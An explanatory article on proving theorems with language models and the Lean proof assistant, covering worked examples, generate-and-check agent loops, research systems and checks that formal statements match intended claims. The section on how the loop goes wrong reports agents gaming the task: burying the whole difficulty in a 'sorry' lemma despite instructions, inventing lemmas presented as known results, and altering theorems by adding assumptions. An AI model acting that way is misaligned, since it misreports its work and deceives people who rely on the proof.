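# Conversational theorem proving: how people and language models build checked proofs together

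## What does it mean to prove a theorem in conversation with a machine?

Conversational theorem proving is a way for a person to write mathematical proofs with a language model and a proof assistant. The person writes in ordinary language, and the language model, a program of the kind behind ChatGPT and Claude, turns that into formal proof. The proof assistant is a program in which people write definitions, theorems and proofs in an exact formal language, and it checks every step mechanically. If something is missing or wrong, it shows what remains unproved, and the person or the model responds, until nothing is left to prove.

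Proof assistants are older than language models. The first working ones date from the late 1960s, and the main ones today are Lean, Rocq (until recently called Coq) and Isabelle. Most conversational systems use Lean, which the computer scientist Leonardo de Moura first developed at Microsoft Research to certify that software was free of bugs. For decades the obstacle to using proof assistants was labour. A formal proof that the seL4 operating system behaves correctly took more than 20 person-years, according to *Formal Mathematical Reasoning* (Yang, Poesia and colleagues, 2024). Mathematicians faced a further problem. The number theorist Alex Kontorovich said in September 2025 that he could not even state most of the theorems he cared about in a proof assistant, let alone prove them, because the formal libraries lacked the groundwork.

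Language models have quickly made this work much easier. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, recalls that in February 2026 it was difficult to get a model to put a research paper into Lean, and the code was extremely poor. By November, more than a dozen people in Taylor's mathematical community had verified papers of their own. Taylor had taken a Lean course the previous autumn, missed several lectures, and was, by Taylor's own account, probably the worst student in the class.

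The person knows which theorem they mean and why they want it, and often has an idea of how the proof should go. The model writes formal statements and proof steps far faster than most people can, but some of them are wrong. The proof assistant checks every proof the same way, regardless of who wrote it or how plausible it looks. The roles can overlap, since a model can suggest a theorem worth proving and a person can write a line of Lean, but neither can overrule the proof assistant.

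### A small example

Suppose a student wants a checked proof that the sum of two even numbers is even, and types that sentence. The model first has to write a formal statement, which fixes what is to be proved. In Lean 4, the current version, it could look like this:

```lean
theorem sum_of_evens (m n : ℤ)
    (hm : ∃ a : ℤ, m = 2 * a) (hn : ∃ b : ℤ, n = 2 * b) :
    ∃ c : ℤ, m + n = 2 * c := by
  sorry
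```

The first line introduces two integers, m and n (ℤ denotes the integers). The second assumes that m = 2a for some integer a and n = 2b for some integer b, and names these assumptions `hm` and `hn`. The claim, which follows the colon, is that some integer c satisfies m + n = 2c. The word `by` opens a proof, and `sorry` is Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. Lean still compiles the file, but warns that the theorem uses `sorry`. This lets the student read the statement and agree to it before anyone works on the proof.

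Once the model deletes `sorry`, Lean displays the goal, meaning whatever remains to be proved at that point, along with the facts available there:

```
m n : ℤ
hm : ∃ a, m = 2 * a
hn : ∃ b, n = 2 * b
⊢ ∃ c, m + n = 2 * c
```

Everything above the sign ⊢ can be used in the proof, and what follows the sign is the goal. The writer works backwards from the goal by entering a tactic, a command that either closes the goal or transforms it into one or more new goals, ideally simpler ones. The writer then reads the result and enters the next tactic.

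The student now writes: take m = 2a and n = 2b. The model translates the first half of that as `obtain ⟨a, ha⟩ := hm`, which takes the number that `hm` promises, calls it a, and records the equation about it under the name `ha`:

```
m n : ℤ
hn : ∃ b, n = 2 * b
a : ℤ
ha : m = 2 * a
⊢ ∃ c, m + n = 2 * c
```

The second half, `obtain ⟨b, hb⟩ := hn`, does the same for n:

```
m n a : ℤ
ha : m = 2 * a
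b : ℤ
hb : n = 2 * b
⊢ ∃ c, m + n = 2 * c
```

The goal is unchanged, but there is more to work with. The two steps also prevent a mistake that beginners make on paper, writing m = 2a and n = 2a, which proves the theorem only for two equal numbers. They prevent it because Lean supplies a new number each time, whatever letter the writer chooses.

To prove that some c exists, it is enough to name one and show that it works. Logicians call such a number a witness. Here the model goes wrong. A language model computes a probability for each possible next piece of text, and the chatbot around it usually picks at random according to those probabilities, so the same request can produce a good line today and a bad one tomorrow. This time the line is `use a * b`, which offers the product of a and b as the witness. Lean accepts the line, because a times b is a perfectly good integer, and the goal becomes:

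```
⊢ m + n = 2 * (a * b)
```

Next the model writes `rw [ha, hb]`, which replaces m and n by what the two equations give for them:

```
⊢ 2 * a + 2 * b = 2 * (a * b)
```

It finishes with `ring`, a tactic that proves equations that follow from the ordinary laws of addition and multiplication. This equation doesn't, so Lean marks the proof with the error `unsolved goals` and prints the leftover equation, rearranged into Lean's standard order.

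That leftover equation is the most useful part of the exchange. The student can check it without knowing Lean. When a and b are both 1, the left side is 4 and the right side is 2. The equation holds when a and b are both 2, so testing the model's idea on 4 + 4 would not have revealed the mistake. Lean's error means only that `ring` did not prove the equation, not that the equation is false. A true equation that needed a different tactic would have produced the same kind of error. Someone still has to decide whether the step is wrong or just unfinished, and both the person and the model can help.

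In this case the student writes that the halves should be added, not multiplied (a decent model would probably get there from the error message alone). The model changes one line to `use a + b`, and the goal is now:

```
⊢ m + n = 2 * (a + b)
```

The same rewriting step as before turns it into:

```
⊢ 2 * a + 2 * b = 2 * (a + b)
```

This time `ring` succeeds, and Lean displays "No goals". The whole proof is five lines long:

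```lean
  obtain ⟨a, ha⟩ := hm
  obtain ⟨b, hb⟩ := hn
  use a + b
  rw [ha, hb]
  ring
```

Lean then makes one more check, which the user does not see. Tactics are programs and may contain bugs, so Lean does not assume that their results are correct. As the tactics run, they build the complete proof as a single formal object, which Lean passes to its kernel, the small core of the system that accepts or rejects every finished proof. In Lean, a statement is a type, in the sense that a variable in a program has a type, and a proof is an expression of that type, so the kernel checks the proof by checking the expression's type. For the student's theorem, the expression unpacks the two assumptions and ends in a pair: the number a + b and a proof that doubling it gives m + n. The kernel does not use the conversation that led to this expression, so a person who accepts the result has to trust the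 kernel and the statement, but not the model or the tactics.

The exception is `sorry`. If the model had written `sorry` instead of `ring` when the witness was still a times b, the file would have compiled with a warning, even though the equation was false. A development that contains `sorry` is a plan for a proof. Such plans are very useful, and for long proofs mathematicians write them as blueprints, which split an argument into linked lemmas. But a step marked `sorry` may be false, not just tedious to prove.

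In practice no one would write out those five lines, because the result is already in Mathlib, the large shared library of formal mathematics for Lean. Mathlib has its own definition of an even number (n is even when n = r + r for some r) and a theorem called `Even.add` that proves the result in one citation. The library has over two million lines, and Taylor says it covers most of undergraduate mathematics, a good part of graduate mathematics and some research topics. Using it can make a proof much shorter. In *The Shape of Math To Come*, Kontorovich (2025) had a model break down the short textbook proof that the square root of 2 is irrational, translate the pieces into Lean and fill them in, with some help from him. The result took 140 lines, mostly because the textbook skips steps that no human reader needs, such as why a fraction can be written so that its top and bottom are not both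 even. Mathlib already had the theorem under the name `irrational_sqrt_two`.

### From ordinary language to Lean and back

The model translated the student's sentence into a Lean statement and "take m = 2a" into a tactic. Researchers call this autoformalization, the translation of ordinary mathematical language into a formal language by machine. The reverse is informalization, in which the model puts a formal statement, a goal or an error message into ordinary words, such as telling the student that they still have to show 2a + 2b = 2ab. Informalization has usually been easier. Yang and colleagues cite an early experiment in which one language model correctly formalized about 30 percent of a set of competition-level statements and correctly informalized over 70 percent of a harder, undergraduate-level set. Models have improved enormously since, so the gap between the two figures matters more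 than the figures themselves.

A formal statement or step is faithful if it means what the person intended. The kernel cannot check this. If the model had dropped the 2 and written that some integer c satisfies m + n = c, Lean would have accepted a proof at once, even though that claim holds for any two integers. Some mathematicians organize their work around this risk. Taylor distinguishes autoformalization, where the model writes the Lean with little human input, from "semi-autoformalization", where a person guides the definitions and statements and the model does the rest. Taylor uses the first to check quickly that a theorem is correct and the second to explore how a proof or a whole field fits together, and adds that formalizing by hand, to the standard of Mathlib, may still give the deepest understanding of a theorem.

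The hope for such a partner predates the technology. In 2000 the mathematician Timothy Gowers published an essay called "Rough Structure and Classification", which imagines a dialogue between a mathematician and a computer two to three decades ahead. The mathematician asks whether, for any fixed proportion δ and large enough N, every set containing at least that proportion of the numbers from 1 to N must contain three numbers of the form a, a + d, a + 2d. The computer says yes, because you can pick any a in the set and let d be 0. This answer is correct but useless, and it is an error of faithfulness, because the mathematician clearly meant three different numbers but had not said so. Once the mathematician rules out d = 0, the computer suggests an induction, which the mathematician dismisses as no help. When asked for an example, the computer produces the set beginning 1, 2, 4, 5, 10, 11,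 13, 14 and notices that it resembles the Cantor set, a well-known fractal. This resemblance yields a numerical bound. Gowers's point, as Kontorovich quotes him, was that the computer is very helpful "while not doing anything particularly clever". Gowers also foresaw a "golden age" in which such assistants would leave room for human insight, and *Doubly Saturated Ramsey Graphs* (2026), a combinatorics paper, argues that mathematics is now entering it. His description of the computer as not particularly clever fits less well today. In his own contribution to *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026), which concerns how many pairs among n points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart, Gowers calls this the first famous open problem, at least in his mathematical circles, that an AI solved with no human intervention after someone gave it the problem.

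### Other ways of using a machine on a proof

Gowers's computer talks like a modern chatbot, and in the opening of the dialogue it has no separate checker. Many mathematicians now work this way, describing a problem to a chatbot and then judging its argument themselves. That would have been enough for the even numbers example, since any reader can see that a + b is the right witness.

Errors become a problem when the argument is long. Kontorovich calculates that if a model gets each step right 99 percent of the time, a proof with 1,000 independent steps has a 0.99^1,000 chance of being entirely right, or about 0.004 percent. He acknowledges that this is too pessimistic as a prediction of what models can do, because steps are not independent and models get better. In 2025 several AI systems reached gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and about half of them worked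 purely in natural language, so a model evidently does not need a proof assistant to find correct proofs.

His other argument is harder to dismiss because it applies even to models that are usually right. Imagine a system that writes 100 research papers a day, of which 99 are correct. Nobody knows which one is flawed, so a careful reader has to check all 100, and checking a paper can take nearly as much work as writing it. He would rather have a system that produced 10 papers a year, each with a formally verified proof. Human mathematicians publish mistakes too, perhaps in more than one paper in 100, but he answers that readers have learned to judge human authors by the quality of the exposition and by whether the claims fit with known results. These signals don't help when every paper comes from the same machine. His argument is strong for a hundred pages of estimates but weak for half a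 page of algebra. He adds that the reader must be able to read formal statements well enough to see that they express the intended claims. After about 10 hours of class time, Taylor could check with confidence that Taylor's own papers had been formalized correctly, which suggests that this skill doesn't take long to learn.

At the other extreme is the automatic prover that runs alone. A person gives it a formal statement and waits. In the design that Yang and colleagues describe as the most common in 2024, a neural network suggests tactics for the current goal and a search program tries them. The search builds a tree, with goals as nodes and tactics as branches, until some path leaves no goals to prove. In the even-numbers example, `use a * b` would have been one branch among many, and the prover would have dropped it without showing it to anyone.

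Such provers can be very strong. In May 2025 Kontorovich tried AlphaProof, a prover from Google DeepMind, on a lemma he needed for a number theory project: that the Riemann zeta function has absolute value at least 1 near the point s = 1. This is immediate to a specialist, because the function goes to infinity there, but proving it in Lean takes many steps. AlphaProof found a proof even though it had trained on competition problems that never involve such material. Even an expert in Lean could barely follow the proof, but Kontorovich didn't mind, because he already knew why the lemma was true and Lean's acceptance let him move on. AlphaProof also searches for a proof of a statement and a proof of its negation at the same time. This would have helped the student, since AlphaProof can prove that a step is false where `ring` only gets stuck.

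A person who hands a statement to an automated prover has no say in the work until the result comes back. This doesn't matter when the lemma is routine and the search succeeds, but it matters a good deal when the search fails or when the person also wants to understand the proof. Kontorovich does not want full automation for his own work. He would happily step in whenever he saw a quick way to cut down the search, and his plan for formalizing mathematics treats a prover like AlphaProof as one component in a process that a person can steer. Conversation and solitary search are compatible in that sense, and a conversational system may well pass a difficult goal to a prover and return with the answer.

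The remaining alternative is a tool inside the editor, such as Lean Copilot, that offers suggestions to someone already writing a proof in Lean. After the two `obtain` lines, the tool could read the goal and propose `use a + b`, and the student would accept it or type something else. Lean checks the line either way, so a bad suggestion does little harm. But the student must already have written the statement in Lean, be able to read the goals, and have a plan for the proof, because the tool works only from the formal goal and perhaps a library of known lemmas. It can't use a remark such as "add the halves", which in a conversation could change the next five lines or the whole strategy. For a conversation to work this way, the model has to see what the checker printed as well as what the person typed.

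## How does a language model talk to a proof checker?

A language model generates text from its prompt, the text it receives as input, so it can react to Lean's error message only if the message is in the prompt. A person can put it there by hand, pasting the theorem into a chatbot, the chatbot's answer into Lean, and Lean's error back into the chatbot, then repeating the last two steps until the proof compiles. This works, but it is tedious, and the person contributes nothing to the proof.

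In April 2023, a few weeks after OpenAI released its model GPT-4, four Lean users automated the copying between it and Lean. Morrison (2023) introduced their program as a "conversational tactic" in *sagredo*, a thread on the Lean community's chat forum. The user types `sagredo` in a proof, at a place where a tactic would go. While an ordinary tactic such as `ring` runs a fixed procedure, `sagredo` repeatedly sends the goal to GPT-4, tries the reply in Lean, and sends the errors and remaining goals back to GPT-4. The next day, Gadgil and Morrison (2023) discussed the common complaint that language models talk nonsense. Morrison agreed, but argued that the models should be connected to Lean because it is "really good at detecting nonsense".

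### The generate-and-check loop

Most systems since then run some version of the same loop. In outline:

```
file   = the theorem, with sorry as its proof
prompt = instructions + file

repeat until the budget runs out:
    edit   = model(prompt)
    file   = file with the edit applied
    report = Lean(file)        # errors and remaining goals
    if report has no errors and file has no sorry:
        return file            # proved
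    prompt = prompt + edit + report

return "no proof found"
```

In the even-numbers example, Lean's error message for `use a * b` would be added to the prompt after the first pass. The model's input on the second pass would then contain both the failed proof and the equation where it failed, making the model much more likely to write `use a + b` next.

Everything in the outline except the call to the model is ordinary code, which engineers call the harness. The harness keeps the file, chooses how much of the history goes into the next prompt, tracks the budget and stops the run. The model retains nothing between calls. In the summer-school lecture *From Chatbot to Proof Agent*, Stoskopf (2026) points out that proof assistants suit this arrangement unusually well. Lean responds to every step immediately, either with new goals or with a specific error (text it can't parse, a type mismatch,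 a tactic that failed, a timeout), and it leaves no doubt about whether the task is finished.

Small error rates add up over a long proof, as in Kontorovich's calculation. The loop with the checker lets the model retry a failed step using the reason it failed, but doesn't make the model better at any single step.

A language model can send the checker an entire proof or a single tactic at a time. *A Language-Agent Approach to Formal Theorem-Proving* introduced COPRA, a 2023 system in which GPT-4 picked one tactic at a time and the harness returned to an earlier goal when a path failed. Smaller steps get feedback sooner but require many more calls to the model. Agents today mostly vary the step size as they go.

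The budget may be a limit on passes, hours or money. If it runs out, the person learns very little, because the theorem may be false, the model may be too weak, or the proof may have needed only one more pass. Several newer systems, like AlphaProof, therefore also accept a proof of the negation.

### Why Sagredo stayed an experiment

Sagredo had to fit the instructions, the goals and the conversation into 8,000 tokens, where a token is a word or part of one. The second example in Morrison's demonstration video hit that limit. Morrison considered switching to a model with a longer context, or dropping the oldest parts of the conversation and keeping the instructions.

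GPT-4 also mixed up Lean 3 and Lean 4, which have different syntax. The Lean community was then moving to Lean 4, and most Lean 4 code did not exist when OpenAI collected GPT-4's training data (Morrison and Rute, 2023). Sagredo's instructions therefore included a short lesson on the differences. Lean kept changing, so the problem continued after Sagredo. The documentation of *LeanTool*, a utility that lets a model call Lean directly, still attributes models' syntax errors to Lean's rapid changes.

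Sagredo also cost money to run, while ordinary tactics are free. One early user spent $0.07 on two or three runs and then another $1.20 on the day of the announcement. These sums are small, but a person writing a long proof calls tactics hundreds of times. Rute (2024) later wrote that the project never took off, probably because of the expense. Morrison had named a proper test suite as the first priority, but nobody seems to have published one, so there is no measurement of how often Sagredo succeeded.

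*Lean Copilot* (2024) instead uses the inline suggestions described in the previous section. It runs a model from within Lean, optionally on the user's own computer, and suggests the next proof step, a complete proof of the current goal, or relevant library theorems. The person decides what to do with each suggestion, which a harness would otherwise do.

Lean Copilot was published with measurements of its performance, unlike Sagredo. On exercises from the textbook *Mathematics in Lean*, a person using it had to enter 2.08 proof steps by hand on average, against 3.86 with `aesop`, an older Lean tactic that searches by fixed rules. Working alone, Lean Copilot automated 74.2 percent of the steps in a proof on average, against 40.1 percent for `aesop`. These figures don't measure time, and textbook exercises suit such a tool because they are short and already stated in Lean. Still, cutting the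 steps entered by hand by almost half is a real improvement over `aesop`.

### Giving the model tools

In Sagredo, GPT-4 could only reply. Today's agents can also run commands to open a file, edit a few lines, search a library or compile. The important addition for Lean is access to the language server, which supplies the goals and errors that an editor displays as a person types, and which human users rely on constantly. With it, an agent can look up the goal in the middle of a half-written proof, whereas Sagredo had to wait for a report on its latest attempt.

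In *Numina-Lean-Agent*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) connected Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose programming agent, to a set of such tools without training a model for the purpose.

| Tool | What it gives the agent |
|---|---|
| `lean_file_outline` | the structure of a Lean file |
| `lean_goal` | the goal, and the facts available, at a chosen place |
| `lean_diagnostic_messages` | Lean's errors and warnings |
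| `lean_run_code` | the result of compiling a separate snippet |
| `lean_multi_attempt` | the results of several tactics at the same place |
| `lean_local_search`, `lean_loogle` | theorems that exist in the project or in Mathlib |
| LeanDex | theorems that match a description in ordinary language |
| Informal Prover | a proof in ordinary language, written by one model and checked by another |
| Discussion Partner | another language model's advice |

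With `lean_multi_attempt`, the even-numbers mistake would hardly have slowed the work, because the agent could have tried `use a * b` and `use a + b` side by side, each with the remaining steps attached, and kept the one that left no goals. The documentation for *lean lsp mcp*, the package that supplies the language-server tools, describes an optional mode that runs such trials about five times faster. Mathlib has changed since the model was trained, so looking up a theorem with the search tools is safer than recalling it.

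Liu and colleagues tested the agent on the 2025 Putnam competition, an annual contest for undergraduates in North America, using formal statements that another team had written. The agent proved all twelve problems. They budgeted about $50 for most problems and about $1,000 for the hardest, which took 34 hours. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) also lists AxiomProver, which proved all twelve, and Seed-Prover 1.5, which proved eleven and whose developers trained the model itself to use tools.

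Liu and colleagues' agent solved eleven problems with the Informal Prover and four without it. The Informal Prover is a loop in which one model writes a proof in ordinary language and a second model criticizes it, for up to twenty rounds, until the second model has approved the proof three times independently. On one problem, this loop led to a formal proof within five rounds, while ten separate attempts without revision did not. So the agent's main difficulty on these problems was finding the argument, not writing the Lean. The comparison does not measure how much the language-server tools helped, because Liu and colleagues did not test the agent without them. The same agent later formalized a research result together with a mathematician and a Lean expert.

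### Training a model on the exchange

Early language models trained specifically to write proofs could not use a proof checker's feedback. In *Tool-Assisted Multi-Turn Theorem Proving with LLMs*, Gupta, Limperg and Ghai (2025) gave DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a small model trained to write Lean proofs, eight consecutive attempts at each problem and showed it Lean's errors after each failure. The model solved many problems on the first attempt but almost none on later ones, and it often wrote incoherent text after seeing an error message. This is probably because its training data consisted mostly of finished proofs, with very few corrections.

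Gupta and colleagues made the missing data, starting with about 120,000 correct proofs that an existing prover had generated. Around 75,000 of these contained several intermediate claims, and they turned each of those proofs into a sequence of stages. The first stage is a skeleton that states only the intermediate claims, with `sorry` in place of each proof. Each later stage replaces a few of the `sorry`s, and the last has none. Lean accepts every stage, so the model learns to make a plan that compiles before it fills in the details. A larger language model then wrote the reasoning that might connect one stage to the next.

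Gupta and colleagues also needed examples of mistakes being corrected. They got some by pairing wrong proofs the prover had already produced with correct ones. Few of these involved small, local errors, so they also had a language model introduce errors into correct proofs, then ran Lean on the results to confirm that each was broken and to record the error message. Together, the two methods gave about 27,000 examples of error correction.

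They trained Qwen3-8B, a small general model, on this material in stages and tested it on miniF2F, a set of competition problems in Lean, with eight attempts per problem. Before this training, the model solved 6 percent of the problems. After training on finished proofs only, it solved 38.9 percent, and it would have done better with eight fresh starts than with eight rounds of feedback. After training on the staged proofs and the repairs, it solved 50.4 percent. It solved 58.6 percent when the harness showed it only the problem, its latest attempt and Lean's latest report instead of the whole conversation. Running four such sessions in parallel raised this to 68.9 percent.

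Gupta and colleagues were surprised that dropping old parts of the conversation helped. It seems to be good practice, at least for a small model, probably because the latest attempt contains everything needed for the next repair and old errors are only a distraction. In 2023, Sagredo's short context had looked like a defect, and Morrison's idea of dropping old parts of the conversation had looked like a workaround. The scores are now out of date, since the best provers had already passed 80 percent on miniF2F in 2025 (with 32 attempts per problem), and Stoskopf describes the benchmark as more or less saturated. But eight rounds with feedback beat 32 independent attempts by the versions of the model that had not learned to repair errors, which is good evidence that the exchange with Lean helps in a way that more guessing does not.

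In one of the published runs, the model had to prove that y = 10 if the square root of 19 + 3y is 7. It first wrote a skeleton with three claims, 19 + 3y = 49, 3y = 30 and y = 10, and Lean reported that the outline was correct but three goals remained. The model then filled them in, citing a theorem called `Real.sqrt_sq_eq_iff`, and Lean returned the error `unknown constant` because no theorem has that name. On the next attempt the model cited `Real.sq_sqrt`, which exists and works here.

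### What the loop can do on open problems

Competition problems have known solutions. Google DeepMind ran the first large test on problems without them, using an agent called AlphaProof Nexus. The test covered 353 formal statements of problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős and his collaborators had left open, taken from Thomas Bloom's catalogue, and 492 conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), a database of number sequences. Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026) reported in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* that the agent solved 9 Erdős problems and proved 44 OEIS conjectures.

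The agent kept a shared collection of unfinished proofs. A cheaper model continually ranked them, much as chess players are ranked, so that the search could return to the most promising. The agent could also pass individual gaps to AlphaProof. On Erdős problem 125, for example, AlphaProof proved all but one of the steps in the agent's draft. The language model flagged the remaining step as too big and split it into three lemmas, and AlphaProof then proved everything that was left.

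Afterwards Tsoukalas and colleagues tried a basic agent, very nearly the loop outlined above, on the nine problems. Several copies of the agent work without sharing anything. Each copy edits the file, and Lean compiles it after every edit. If a session ends without a proof, the model writes what it has learned into the file as comments, and a new session starts from that file alone. The prompt mentions George Dantzig, who solved two open problems in statistics because he mistook them for homework.

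The basic agent solved all nine problems. It cost roughly half as much as the elaborate agent on most of them, but on the two hardest the elaborate agent cost between a half and a fifth as much as the basic one. The basic agent solved none of them when it ran on smaller language models, and neither did AlphaProof on its own. This is strong evidence that the loop and a good model account for most of the success. It is weaker evidence that the elaborate design is unnecessary, because the basic agent was not run on the 344 statements on which the elaborate one had failed, and did not have to find out which problems were within reach. The reported cost of a few hundred dollars per solved problem also excludes those failures.

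Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, count seven problems among the nine statements, of which the agent fully settled four. For the others, it proved two parts out of three, a variant, or one reading of an ambiguous question.

Adamczewski (2026), in *OEIS Open*, then ran the 492 OEIS conjectures again with an even plainer agent, made up of a model, a command line, a text editor and a display of the remaining budget. With at most $50 per conjecture, Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 147 of them, more than three times as many as AlphaProof Nexus, at a similar cost per success. Claude Opus 4.8 came out about three months after the model inside AlphaProof Nexus, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from the simpler design and how much from the better model. Adamczewski also tested different designs with the same model, and neither access to 476,000 mathematics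 papers nor a more complex agent that could delegate work made any difference on a sample of 100 conjectures.

An OEIS conjecture can be easy because nobody has tried it. For nearly half of the 492 conjectures, the database lists no references for the sequence, and Adamczewski did not recheck that every formal statement matched its original. Adamczewski and Bloom therefore chose 68 of Erdős's conjectures that specialists care about, and gave each of five models one attempt at each, with a limit of $300. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two, and the other four models resolved none. As of September 2026, more attempts with larger budgets had brought GPT-6 Astra's total to five, including a disproof of a conjecture from 1931, for more than $220,000 in computing costs. Two of the five proofs were found in only one attempt out of three, so a single failed run on a hard problem is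 weak evidence that the model can't solve it.

### How the loop goes wrong

The most common errors are also the most harmless. A model cites a theorem under a name that Mathlib has since changed, or one that never existed, and Lean rejects it. In the square-root example, this mistake produced two error messages, `unknown constant` and then another because the rewriting step had nothing to rewrite with. A model that tries to repair the second will waste a pass. Version differences also cause errors. Gupta and colleagues checked their training data with one version of Lean and ran their tests on an older one, and they acknowledge that they may have lost a few correct proofs as a result. A search tool and a fixed version of the library prevent most of these errors.

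Repairs that go in circles cost more. Stoskopf describes agents that switch back and forth between two versions of a file, and others that keep the same false assumption through every pass until the money runs out. Long histories seem to make this worse. Liu and colleagues found that their agent followed instructions badly once its context grew too long, and they got past their hardest Putnam problem by handing its central lemma to a separate agent with a fresh context. However, a new session may repeat the old one's dead ends, so the basic agent leaves comments for the next one.

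Sometimes the obstacle is one that no mathematician would notice. On paper, the real number 3 and the non-negative real number 3 are the same, but Lean gives them different types, and a proof has to convert between them explicitly. In one case this conversion alone stopped Liu and colleagues' agent, which finished the proof after they had handled the conversions in advance. A person who knows some Lean can be very useful here, even without following the rest of the argument.

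An agent can also appear to make progress while avoiding the problem. When Tsoukalas and colleagues looked at the best unfinished proofs from failed runs, they often found that the whole difficulty remained in one `sorry` lemma, which restated the theorem in slightly different words. The model did this even when told not to. Other drafts relied on `sorry` lemmas that the model had made up but described as known results from the literature. Counting the remaining `sorry`s would have made these drafts look nearly finished.

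The most serious failure is proving an easier statement than the one given. An agent that can edit the whole file can also change the theorem, and it may have a good reason to. When one of the lemmas in Liu and colleagues' project was false as written, their agent added the assumption that made it true. To prevent unwanted changes, AlphaProof Nexus lets the model edit only marked parts of the file. A separate program compares the finished theorem with the original and rejects any proof that still depends on `sorry` or on an added axiom.

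## How does a person know that the machine is proving the theorem they meant?

AlphaProof Nexus can reject an altered theorem because it has the original formal statement to compare with. In a conversation, the original is a sentence in ordinary language, and the model writes the first formal version of it. If that version is wrong, the loop works on the wrong theorem from then on, and Lean does not detect the error.

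An exchange from 2022 is a small example. Lean Chat was an extension for the editor VS Code, which Azerbayev (2022), in *Lean Chat is publicly available*, announced on the Lean community's forum. The user typed a theorem in ordinary mathematical writing, and Codex, an OpenAI language model, replied with a formal statement but no proof. The user could then ask for corrections in plain words. On 17 August the mathematician Johan Commelin entered "There are infinitely many prime numbers." The forum's archive has lost the logical symbols, but with them restored the reply was:

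```lean
theorem infinite_primes : ∃ (p : ℕ), prime p :=
```

The sign ∃ means "there exists" and ℕ stands for the natural numbers, so the claim is only that some natural number is prime. Anyone could prove it by naming the number 2. Commelin objected that this "only says that a prime exists" and that he wanted infinitely many. The model tried again:

```lean
theorem infinite_primes : ∀ (p : ℕ), ∃ (q : ℕ), prime q ∧ q > p :=
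```

Here ∀ means "for every" and ∧ means "and". The statement means that for every number p there is a prime q larger than p. This correctly expresses that there are infinitely many primes, although the word "infinity" does not appear in it. If there were only finitely many primes, p could be the largest of them, and no larger prime q would exist.

Commelin wrote no Lean, and two short sentences from him were enough. But he had to read the first attempt closely, because it was also named `infinite_primes` and a theorem's name has no effect on what Lean checks.

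Two days earlier he had pasted in Burnside's theorem from Wikipedia, with garbled formatting. The theorem is that a finite group is solvable if its number of elements has the form p^a q^b for primes p and q. The model's statement was right except for one word, `solvable`, where the library's name was `is_solvable`. Lean would have reported the unknown name at once, but the much worse mistake about the primes would have compiled. When Commelin tried a theorem about Lie groups, the model got the conclusion wrong and left out an assumption. Lean Chat stopped working after OpenAI withdrew Codex, but people still correct statements this way, now in general chatbots.

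### What the kernel never sees

Commelin's English sentence never reaches the kernel, so a better kernel could not have caught the mistake. The harm caused by a wrong statement depends on the direction of the error.

The dangerous error is a statement weaker than the intended one, because it is easier to prove. *ProofVMM* (Mickus and Petkevičius, 2026) gives the example of the inequality √(ab) ≤ (a + b)/2, which holds for all non-negative a and b. If the model instead assumes that a and b are at least 1, the theorem is still true and Lean will accept a proof, but the theorem no longer covers a = 1/2. Extra assumptions and narrower conclusions both weaken a statement in this way.

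A statement that is too strong is often false, and then no proof exists. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives a faulty formal version of Fermat's Last Theorem in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), from his Lean blog, the Xena Project. In this version, no natural numbers x, y and z satisfy xᵏ + yᵏ = zᵏ when the exponent k is 3 or more. This is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, but the error is easy to miss. An agent could waste a great deal of money trying to prove this statement, but it could not succeed. It would be worse if the agent noticed the problem and, without saying so, added an assumption that assumes too much.

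Other statements go wrong because the library's conventions differ from those on paper. Every function in Lean must return a value for every input of the right type, so Mathlib sets the square root of a negative number to 0. If the model replaces the two assumptions a ≥ 0 and b ≥ 0 with the single assumption a + b ≥ 0, the inequality is still provable, but it now also covers a = 10 and b = −1, where the left side, √(−10), equals 0 in Lean.

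### Ways to expose a wrong statement

Informalization is the simplest test. A model that has not seen the original translates the Lean statement back into ordinary language, and the person compares the two. The first attempt at the primes would have come back as "there is a prime number", which is clearly not the theorem Commelin wanted. *EconCSLib* (2026), a project for formalizing research in economics and computation, has a review page that shows the paper's text, the Lean statement and the model's translation side by side, and a person records whether they match. The translating model never sees the paper, presumably because it might otherwise repeat the paper's wording. Mismatched statements have been the project's most common fault. In one kind of mismatch, the claim appears among the theorem's assumptions, so there is nothing left to prove.

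Translating a formal statement back into words can hide differences of convention. A textbook exercise asks for a proof that a nonempty set of real n × n matrices, closed under products and inverses, contains the identity matrix. One agent expressed "closed under inverses" as: if A is in the set, so is `A⁻¹`. This translates back into English as the textbook's own phrase. But Mathlib defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as the zero matrix, so the set containing only the zero matrix meets every assumption without containing the identity.

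A search for counterexamples would be the better test here, since the zero matrix is among the first things to try. *ProofPatch* (2026) runs such searches automatically with random values, and it also looks for assumptions that contradict each other. On a collection of statements whose faithfulness was already known, the two tests flagged 47 statements, 45 of which were wrong. But they found only 5 to 8 percent of the unfaithful statements, so passing them is very weak evidence that a statement is faithful. Most of the unfaithful statements they missed were true and consistent but about the wrong thing. Commelin's first attempt, for example, has no counterexample and no assumptions that could contradict one another.

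Contradictory assumptions are easy to write by accident. In the even-numbers theorem, one wrong symbol is enough:

```lean
theorem sum_of_evens (m n : ℤ)
    (hm : ∀ a : ℤ, m = 2 * a) (hn : ∃ b : ℤ, n = 2 * b) :
    ∃ c : ℤ, m + n = 2 * c
```

The assumption `hm` now requires m to equal 2a for every integer a, so m must be both 0 and 2. No number satisfies this, so the theorem applies to nothing. Lean would accept a proof of it, and also a proof that m + n = 7. A person can test for this by asking the prover to derive a contradiction from the assumptions alone. Finding an example that satisfies them is a better test, because failing to find a contradiction doesn't show that there is none. With the correct assumptions, m = 4 and n = 6 is such an example. In *Numina Fuse*, Asher, Cao and colleagues (2026) made their reviewing agents look first for counterexamples and unsatisfiable assumptions,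 after people had found errors in the statements of their Kakeya conjecture formalization.

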